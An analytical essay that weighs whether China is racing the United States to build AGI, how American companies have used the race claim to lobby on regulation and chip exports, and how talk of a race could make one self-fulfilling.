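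Chinese officials and scientists have also become more concerned about safety. National safety standards now cover loss of control over AI, according to the introduction to *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host interviewed Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, and concluded that China did not sound like a country racing toward superintelligence. The Believer, however, argues that people who worry that AI could escape human control must think very powerful AI is possible, so they may also want to build it.

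The documents are strong evidence about what most of the Chinese state is doing. Chinese leaders use these plans to tell thousands of local officials and state companies where to put their effort, which wouldn't work if the real goal were secret. But government plans don't necessarily reveal what companies are doing. In 2025, Trump's advisers were dismissing the idea of imminent AGI while American companies spent enormous sums trying to build it. Someone who had read only official American papers could easily have missed the companies' efforts.

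### Money and computing power

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. The figures in the first two rows of the table come from ChinaTalk, and those in the last row come from Transformer. Stargate is a data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment by large technology companies | Alibaba: $17.5 billion (planned, 2025–2027) | Amazon: $77.8 billion; Microsoft: $75.6 billion; Google: $52.6 billion (2024) |
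| Yearly spending under a large AI programme | Bank of China: $28 billion | Stargate: $100 billion (intended) |
| Money for a single developer | Zhipu: about $2 billion in total | OpenAI: $13 billion from Microsoft alone |

The American companies have since increased their spending. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That averages more than $160 billion each, about nine times what Alibaba planned to spend per year.

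Chinese funding also has to cover more fields. The Bank of China's five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme supports robots, new materials, biological manufacturing and low-flying aircraft as well as chips, data and algorithms. The Skeptic adds that Chinese state banks are risk-averse and unlikely to bet on speculative research. The Believer replies that the Bank of China's chairman named computing centres as a priority and called large models important for national security.

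A spending gap alone can't show that China isn't racing. Chinese companies have less money, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so they could be trying as hard as American companies while spending less. The Believer argues that these companies would build giant clusters if they could.

How China uses the chips it has is more revealing. The Skeptic cites an estimate that the country added more than 1 million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for ten clusters of 100,000, though many of the chips were probably weaker than the best American ones. Instead, they were scattered among small clusters, many of which were underused. Transformer also found no concerted government effort to centralise computing power, which any serious state project to build AGI by American methods would need.

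The government does have a national computing plan, with eight clusters around the country. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* cites official statistics showing a delay of under 20 milliseconds between nodes in eastern and western China. That is short enough for an office in Shanghai to use a data centre in the west, where power is often cheaper, but far longer than the delay within a single data centre, where chips constantly exchange results while training a large model. The plan therefore seems better suited to serving many users than to one very large training run, though the clusters could give the government a starting point if it later decided to attempt one.

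China's response to Nvidia's H200 chips is also evidence against a short race. After the United States allowed their sale, China limited imports to help its own chip industry, according to Brookings. A government that thought AGI was a year or two away would presumably take every good chip it could get. The limits are still consistent with a longer race, because a government that expected one to last decades might accept a delay now to avoid depending on American suppliers later.

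Chinese developers also get more from their chips than the spending figures suggest. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing power. One reason is sparse attention, in which a model compares each word (or fragment of a word) only with the earlier ones likely to matter, instead of with all of them as a standard model does. Another technique, quantization, stores a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Some of the performance may come from training on the answers of American models, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have complained, but Brookings thinks this is only part of the explanation.

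OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since then, but the Chinese results are still evidence against the view that low spending means China isn't a serious competitor. They are weaker evidence about China's goals, because a company that wants to automate factories and one that wants to build AGI would both start by training the best general model they could afford.

### What company heads and scientists say they want

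Some of China's best AI developers are trying to build AGI, and their heads say so openly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, speaks of research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

Alibaba may be the most important case because it has far more money than the start-ups. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in early 2025 that AGI was the company's ultimate goal. He expected AGI to do more than 80 percent of what people can do and reasoned that, since wages make up half of the world's economic output, it would create the world's largest industry. That September he told Alibaba's cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. The next month NBC News reported that China was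 "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Rendall and colleagues cite this report, although it fits poorly with their own view.

Wu's reasons are commercial. He wants to sell a product that can do much of the world's paid work, and he could want that even if the Chinese government had no interest in dominating the United States. His statements therefore show that Chinese companies are competing to build AGI, but not that the Chinese state is.

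Other executives are more doubtful. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, has backed away from building its own large models. "AGI" can also be little more than a fashionable word. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles". ByteDance and other technology companies sent flowers for its opening.

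Investors have been cautious too, though DeepSeek's success impressed some of them. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu, who had called believers in AGI delusional, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

DeepSeek's success won Liang meetings with Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks. The Believer sees this as serious recognition by the state. The Skeptic notes that makers of hardware and cars, such as Huawei and BYD, got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang and Li were supposed to discuss the government's annual work report, whose final version mentioned AI+, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. If Liang asked for help with AGI, he doesn't seem to have got it.

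Chinese scientists disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI, according to Transformer. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that language models will get there with enough computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that true AGI needs a body and has to interact with the physical world. On this view, a system that has only read about pouring tea does not understand cups and water as well as one that has handled them.

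China may be pursuing the same goal by a different route, although critics of the race claim often cite these scientists to show that its goals are different. If general intelligence does need a body, then China's work on robots is also work on AGI, and the country may be better placed than its spending on data centres suggests. The new Five-Year Plan makes embodied AI a target industry, and Chinese companies are trying to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. But the simplest explanation is that China is a manufacturing country with an ageing workforce, so the robots are at most weak evidence of a race to AGI.

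### ChinaTalk's verdict and what has changed since

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had changed the conversation, but the excitement mostly led companies to add DeepSeek's models to existing products, including air conditioners. ChinaTalk also criticised its own question because "China" is not one actor. Some founders dream of AGI, while officials want practical results and investors hesitate.

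The verdict came with a warning that it might not last. Two signs of a change would be a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. The tone has shifted a little since April 2025, with Wu's talk of superintelligence and the line about general AI in the Five-Year Plan. But when Transformer looked in 2026, it found no such concentration of resources. The Skeptic's case therefore still seems the stronger one when applied to the government, but it was never very strong when applied to the companies.

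### The race among American companies

If Chinese AI disappeared tomorrow, OpenAI would still have to compete with Google, Anthropic and Meta for customers, researchers and investors, so it would probably not slow down much. This is a good reason to accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the most intense contest for AGI is between American companies. The claim also fits the spending figures, since the companies with the most computing power are American.

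But Chinese companies do compete with American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves write in The Wire China that strong open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their policies on open models. Brookings reports that a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups prefer to build on Chinese models. So it may be more accurate to speak of one commercial contest between American and Chinese companies, with the American companies ahead.

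Anthropic, one of the American competitors, argues in an essay on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It says democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument assumes only that China could catch up and that the consequences would be bad. The argument could therefore hold even if China isn't racing for AGI today.

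What a government can do about a race depends on who is racing. The United States would need China's agreement to stop a race between the two countries, but Congress could pass a law that slowed every American company at once, so none would lose ground to another. They might still lose ground to Chinese developers. How much would depend on how closely those developers were following and whether they could advance without American models to learn from.

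### What public evidence cannot show

The AI+ Initiative does not rule out a secret Chinese laboratory working on superintelligence, because a government can publish one policy and follow another. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nobody could have discovered that programme by reading Soviet public health plans.

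However, a large secret project would be difficult to hide completely, because a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that American intelligence agencies estimate the power use of Chinese data centres from grid data, track smuggled chips, and keep lists of China's most important AI researchers and organisations. Outside researchers can do some of this work with public sources, for example by counting Chinese contributions to important research. The paper also mentions evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI, so a lack of information doesn't justify assuming the worst.

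Small projects are easier to hide. A team trying to steal an American model, or testing a new method that needed few chips, might leave almost no trace in the power grid. The public evidence is therefore much stronger against a Chinese Manhattan Project than against a modest effort to build AGI, which many governments might make with a technology this important.

Intentions can also change quickly. The Soviet atomic project was small until August 1945. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible. If an American company demonstrated something close to superintelligence, Chinese leaders might react the same way. They already have chips, engineers and eight computing clusters.

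Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for racing rested on a forecast of this kind. Amadori and colleagues quote him writing in 2024 about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes in the race to AGI", which implies that it had not yet done so. Evidence that China isn't racing now therefore refutes the claim by many American politicians that a race is already under way, but it doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument. A critic would have to show that China is unlikely to mobilise later, which can't be established from any plan or budget published today.

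China could also reach AGI without racing. If Alibaba built it to sell to businesses, an American official who feared Chinese AGI would be just as worried. But China's motives would matter a great deal in a negotiation, because a government that mainly wants AI for its factories and hospitals would give up very little by promising not to build superintelligence.

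## Who promotes the race claim and what it is used for

Many people in Washington have believed for years that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Some critics think this belief is wrong and that American technology companies are largely to blame for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim make this case in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper released in April 2026. They found that companies and investors used the race claim between 2017 and 2025 to argue for export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation.

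Much of their evidence also appears in the article Liu wrote for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The evidence is mostly public material, such as advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions and donation records. For example, the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

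Examples like these can't show how common the claim was. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure this in a 2020 study of more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. A follow-up study, *Contending Frames* (2021), compared the competition story with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so they don't show how common the claim is now.

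### Four campaigns

In April 2018 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He warned that if American companies could not innovate in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", though in the same answer he accepted that companies should get special consent before using it. A news photographer captured the notes he had brought, which suggested responding to calls to break up Facebook by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

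The company, now called Meta, has kept using the argument. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race. The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

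The second campaign was against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance. Three of the five steps he proposed in response amounted to not regulating AI, according to the journalist Woodhouse in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*.

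The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His stated reason, which differed from the one on the website, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters again invoked China. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the leader of a technology trade group, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The House of Representatives passed the ban in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

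OpenAI used the race claim most thoroughly in its March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for the coming action plan. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Transformer found more than 30 mentions of China in the document and a reference to it in every policy proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train models on copyrighted works, and relief from what it called "overly burdensome state laws".

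The race argument supports some of these requests better than others. If Chinese developers can train on any book and American developers can't, American models might well be worse. But OpenAI could pay for the books. The need to beat China doesn't explain why authors should bear the cost instead of OpenAI's investors.

OpenAI was making the race claim before it appeared in the company's public documents. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

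The fourth campaign targeted the public. In spring 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI, a group tied to the political fund Leading the Future, was paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The fund's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* relays the details, including offers of $5,000 for one TikTok video and a sample message that ended "I'm Team USA!" Some of the influencers did not disclose who was paying them.

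Some people in the industry have also blamed China for opposition to data centres. The chief executive of the American Edge Project wrote that Beijing was trying "to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Experts quoted in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) said it was far-fetched to think China was a significant cause of the opposition. Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably just exploiting an existing argument. A Gallup poll that spring found that 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and propaganda would have to be extraordinarily effective to produce a majority that large.

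### Chip controls and chip sales

The race claim has also supported opposite policies. Under President Biden, it was mainly an argument for keeping advanced chips from China. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Many in this circle feared that China would reach AGI first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built "powerful AI first".

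On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some safety reporting from developers. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks said the release proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Sacks also wanted to let Nvidia sell China all but its latest chips. Nvidia called export controls on chips "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

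Sacks described China as only three to six months behind and called losing the race a disaster, but still wanted to sell China chips, which Woodhouse finds odd. Sacks favored the sales because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. Selling chips is a way to win if winning means that most of the world uses American technology, but it helps China if winning means building AGI first.

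Sacks's plan also depends on China wanting to keep buying American chips, and China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggest that it may not want to. Chinese officials seem to agree with Sacks that dependence on American chips would be bad for China.

The United States has since become more likely to combine AI regulation at home with tougher export controls on China. In Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, Chinese scholars worry that an American backlash against AI will hurt China too. American politicians who want to slow down their own companies may also try to slow Chinese ones by cutting off chips and chip-making tools, because their opponents could otherwise accuse them of handing China a victory. In this scenario, the race claim doesn't prevent regulation at home, but it makes tougher export controls a condition for it.

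People who believe in the race don't always want to win it by going faster. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, thinks AI needs the kind of arms control that stabilised the Cold War. So the race claim alone doesn't settle which policy to choose. Each advocate also has to say what winning means and how dangerous the race is, and the choice of policy often depends mostly on those further claims.

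### Abiri and the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines the argument that the race justifies deregulation. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. He asks only whether a country that gave up safety rules to go faster would become more secure. He doesn't dispute that AI raises real security problems, and he leaves aside whether "arms race" is a good description.

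This would require all of the following:

- dropping safety rules gives the country a lead that lasts;
- the rules would otherwise slow innovation a good deal;
- the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

Abiri rejects all of these. To show that leads don't last, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to give up safety permanently for an advance that rivals can copy within months.

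Someone who wants to race could draw the opposite lesson, that America has to move faster because China is catching up. Whether that follows depends on where the extra speed comes from. Chinese developers may soon copy a new training method, so skipping safety tests to publish it sooner gains little. A data centre is harder to copy. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger against abolishing safety tests than against, say, granting building permits faster. It is also hard to know what a two percent gap on a test means in practice.

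Abiri points out that clear rules can support innovation by reducing uncertainty for companies. For example, a hospital may be more willing to buy an AI system if it knows who is liable when the system makes a mistake. But much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that these generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI rules might also have small effects, but a law that delayed every new model by six months would probably cost AI companies more than pollution limits cost most factories.

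Abiri then argues that deregulation makes a country less secure. In the near term, it removes protections against cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation, such as requirements to disclose where content comes from. In the medium term, AI could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and deregulation would remove checks that might stop them. In the long term, competition to build AGI would push developers to release systems they can't control, and governments would have given up the tools to prevent this. If every country follows the same reasoning and deregulates, they all become more vulnerable, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

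Abiri's biological example is probably his best. One safeguard is to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. This doesn't slow down AI developers, so the race is no reason to drop it. It would also help against an attacker who used a Chinese model. Rules for American developers wouldn't help in that case, since anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and use it without American safeguards. Given Abiri's own evidence that AI spreads quickly, this seriously limits what one country's rules can achieve.

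Many supporters of deregulation would accept some safety rules, but some officials come close to such an extreme view. When Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI in military systems, he said, without estimating either set of risks, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

### From blocking laws to winning subsidies

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says the industry at first used the race claim mainly to stop new laws. These included a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the institute says, companies have also used the claim to get government help, including investment, subsidies and export controls that hold back foreign competitors. Economists call this kind of targeted support industrial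 policy.

AI Now traces this change to the Biden administration, which wanted the government to adopt AI widely and the industry to build more infrastructure, but attached conditions such as security measures and the use of renewable energy. Trump kept the support and dropped the conditions. AI Now thinks the biggest companies are becoming too strategically important to fail, as well as too big. A government that believes it needs OpenAI to beat China will find it hard to break the company up or let it go bankrupt.

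The companies have moved toward the military at the same time:

- In January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on military uses of its tools.
- In November 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to the US government for national security work.
- In February 2025, Google changed its guidelines to allow the use of its AI in weapons and surveillance.

AI Now also argues that supporting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. This seems right as a general warning, since a company with no rivals at home that expects to be rescued has less reason to improve. But it isn't an argument against all state support, since Taiwan's chip industry grew with a lot of government help and became the best in the world. And the leading American AI companies still compete fiercely with each other, so the danger of monopoly lies mostly in the future.

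Some policies that the race inspires hurt parts of the industry. AI Now calls the race a "double-edged sword", because export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and angered the software company Oracle. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own AI. This idea lets Nvidia sell chips to many governments that fear falling behind. The European Commission, for example, has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each.

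### What a speaker's interest proves

A threat can be real even if it is convenient for someone. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* comes close to arguing that the race isn't real because the claim is convenient. It points out that AI is unpopular with Americans and that the Chinese threat is a convenient way to justify it, and it describes the threat as "nothing more than a performative manipulation".

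A speaker's interest in a claim does make their word weaker evidence for it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is racing to build AGI, then hears an American AI company say that it is. If the company had a 90 percent chance of saying this whether or not it was true, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 30 percent. If the company had a 90 percent chance of saying this when it was true but only a 60 percent chance when it was false, the listener should go up to about 39 percent. The estimate should not go down in either case.

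The table shows what some well-known speakers stood to gain. The last example comes from Woodhouse and the others from Transformer.

| Speaker | What he said | What he or his company stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the US on AI | A $249 million defence deal in 2022 |
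| Leopold Aschenbrenner | "The free world's very survival is at stake" | A fund of over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | It doesn't matter "who gets there first" | Sales of chips to China |

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. Karp and Huang both have an interest in what they say, but they nearly contradict each other, so they are unlikely to both be wrong. Checking the claims themselves is more useful. For instance, the size of Wang's contract is a much weaker objection to his claim about spending than the figures for the largest companies, which show American ones far ahead, though he may have meant government spending.

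Some people who promote the race claim appear to believe it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn’t Inevitable* (2024) suggests that companies selling defence technology, and the investors behind them, mostly want profits. But it finds in the early writings of Amodei and Altman a deep conviction that the winner in AI will take everything. Aschenbrenner published his essays before he started his fund, so he may have invested according to beliefs he already held. Anthropic, which has called for tougher chip controls against China, also said that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. That is hard to explain if the company talks about China only to avoid regulation.

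Sincere people can still be wrong, and money can spread a belief without anyone lying. If investors and officials give more money and attention to people who warn about China, those people will have larger companies and more influence than equally sincere people who disagree. Over time, most of the people heard in Washington would support the race.

Evidence about China also comes from people who don't sell AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Beijing's support for its AI industry, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups. It also finds that Chinese discussion of AI focuses more on industry than on AGI. The report therefore supports the claim that China is a serious competitor, but not that both countries are racing to build AGI.

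RAND isn't completely disinterested either. Transformer reports that RAND and CSET both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worries about global catastrophes and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses in the article. It has therefore supported both researchers who helped shape the policy of containing China and journalists who criticise the race.

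Other critics also have aims. AI Now wants to limit the power of large technology companies, a goal that would be harder to defend if a race justified helping them. The *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, whose government would like Americans to worry less about Chinese technology. But the report it relayed was by American journalists and described real payments. Dismissing that report because the *People's Daily* repeated it would be the same mistake as dismissing the Chinese threat because OpenAI talks about it.

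### How much influence the documents can show

The documents in these cases are good evidence of who used the race claim, when, and what they wanted in return. They also show who paid to spread the claim and where it was prepared in advance, as in Zuckerberg's notes. They are much weaker evidence that the claim changed what the government did.

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to tell whether the race argument affects policy. Opponents said the bill would help China, and the governor vetoed it, but he gave another reason. He may have been worried about China without saying so, or he may have cared more about Californian jobs. The next year, lobbyists used the same argument for a ban on state AI laws, and the US Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. Someone who studied only the successful campaigns would overestimate how well the argument works.

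Companies have unusually good access to lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators who hear mostly from companies are likely to pick up the companies' way of describing AI. But this access doesn't prove that companies persuade senators, who may invite witnesses they already agree with.

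AI companies may have learned the race claim from politicians as much as they taught it to them. Many American politicians were hostile to China before AI companies began to lobby seriously, and both parties now use the claim. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wants to "outrace" China by avoiding European-style regulation, while the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has warned that if America falls behind in AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Sacks says that the word "China" gets things done in Washington, but the audience there already wanted to hear it.

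Better evidence would come from inside the government. Internal memos might show whether officials changed their minds after meeting a company, and early drafts of laws might contain sentences that lobbyists wrote. Researchers could also compare similar bills in states with and without a campaign about China. Without that evidence, it is fairly clear that companies have spread the race claim and used it to ask for things they wanted anyway, but much less certain that Washington would have acted differently without them.

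## How talk of a race can bring one about

The claim that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence could be false today and become true because enough people repeated it. American officials who believed it might take steps that gave China a reason to start racing. China's reaction would then seem to prove that the officials had been right all along.

In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that talk of an AI race could help bring one about. They accepted that such talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and governments such as China's had announced ambitious goals. But they distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one and of someone winning it.

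Talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It discourages slow, inclusive discussion of how to use AI well, and it can start or intensify a real race. A real race is dangerous whoever wins, because developers may cut corners on safety and the rivalry may turn into a conflict. If someone wins, a small group gains enormous power, which would be a problem even if the race had been safe.

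Each danger needs a different remedy. For example, a treaty that made both countries test their systems carefully would make a race safer, but it wouldn't stop the winner from abusing its power. Thilo Hagendorff drew on the paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), where he warned that people who think they are in a race may treat ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them completely. He expected fewer precautions whether the race was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

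Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to help deal with these dangers, partly by describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. Researchers are well placed to do this because they know better than most politicians how capable foreign systems are, and because companies that compete to hire them have to care what they think. They can also ask which race someone means. The slides for Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, list separate competitions for researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military applications, and acknowledge that competition can drive innovation. But many of the best researchers work for companies that benefit from the claim that there is a race, so it may be optimistic to expect them to challenge it.

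### The steps from a claim to a race

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to take their money out, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. A race could begin in a similar way:

1. Someone claims that a rival is racing.
2. Officials come to believe it.
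3. They adopt a policy meant to win, such as higher spending or export controls.
4. The rival responds to the policy.
5. The officials take the response as proof of the original claim.

Each side's beliefs about the other matter most if the contest is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind who now runs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge, thinks this is already happening. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she argues that governments in a race with no visible end will follow the principle "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

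The rival's response may also look like racing when it isn't. If China builds chip factories because it can no longer buy American chips, an official in Washington might see them as evidence that China is racing to build AGI. But China would need the chips just as much to run hospital software. The official would be more confident that China was racing, even though it still wasn't.

How far a false claim can go depends on how strongly rivals react to each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described arms races with equations in which each country's military spending depends partly on its rival's. In a simplified version, each country spends a basic amount b for its own reasons, plus a fraction r of what it thinks its rival spends:

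spending = b + r × (estimate of the rival's spending)

If b is 10 and r is 0.8, both countries settle at spending 50, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Suppose one country then starts to overestimate its rival's spending by 30 percent. It thinks the rival spends 65, so it spends more itself. The rival notices and spends more too, and both keep raising their spending until they settle at higher levels. The table shows the result for three values of r.

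| Strength of reaction (r) | True spending at first | False estimate of the rival | Rival's spending in the end | Own spending in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 26 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 65 | 107.1 | 121.4 |

When reactions are strong, the prophecy comes true and the rival ends up spending far more than even the false estimate, but when they are weak, almost nothing happens. With these numbers, the rival's spending reaches the original false estimate only if r is at least about 0.66. Critics of race talk therefore have to show that rivals react strongly to each other, not just that they react.

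### What race messages do to public opinion

Researchers can easily show that people make the race claim. CSET's *Mainframes*, the 2020 study of articles about AI, found it by searching Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for comparisons such as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". Showing that the claim changes anyone's mind is harder. The best way to test this is to give different messages to randomly chosen groups.

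Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their chapter on China, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes three short news articles, each read by a different group. The first quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A fourth group read no article.

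Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

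The nationalist article made little difference. Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, lowering support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the fall at 27 percent, but that figure is hard to interpret because people answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The result could also be a fluke. Three articles and two statements gave six possible effects, and even if none of the articles worked, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one effect would pass the usual statistical test. Hawking's article contained the same warning about war, so it is also odd that it had so little effect.

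The experiment has a bigger problem as a test of race talk, because Zhang and Dafoe told all the participants, including those who read no article, that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The nationalist article may have added little because this introduction had already influenced them. To measure the effect of the race claim itself, researchers would need a comparison group that never heard it.

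About 52 percent of participants asked about China already rated its AI research above average or best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Zhang and Dafoe thought news stories about China catching up might explain this.

A more recent experiment, described in the blog post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, directly tested whether talk of conflict might be self-fulfilling. Half of the 42 participants first had to imagine being president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All the participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. Imagining this may have made people more hopeful about cooperation, the opposite of what one would expect if talk of conflict were self-fulfilling. But the participants all came from one online community with a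 strong interest in AI risk, and each group had only about 21 people. If people's estimates typically varied by 25 percentage points, a difference between the groups of less than about 15 points could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment shows that race talk makes ordinary people want to race. The results may not apply to the officials who shape policies such as export controls, and national security advisers are hard to recruit for randomised experiments.

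### Export controls as a test

The evidence that officials acted on a belief in a race is more direct. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who had spoken privately with Biden's senior advisers, including the national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The reporters wrote in January 2025 that, whatever these officials said in public about misinformation or jobs, they had calculated every move to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Officials who were about to leave office had some reason to present themselves as tough on China, but their policies were consistent with the reporters' account.

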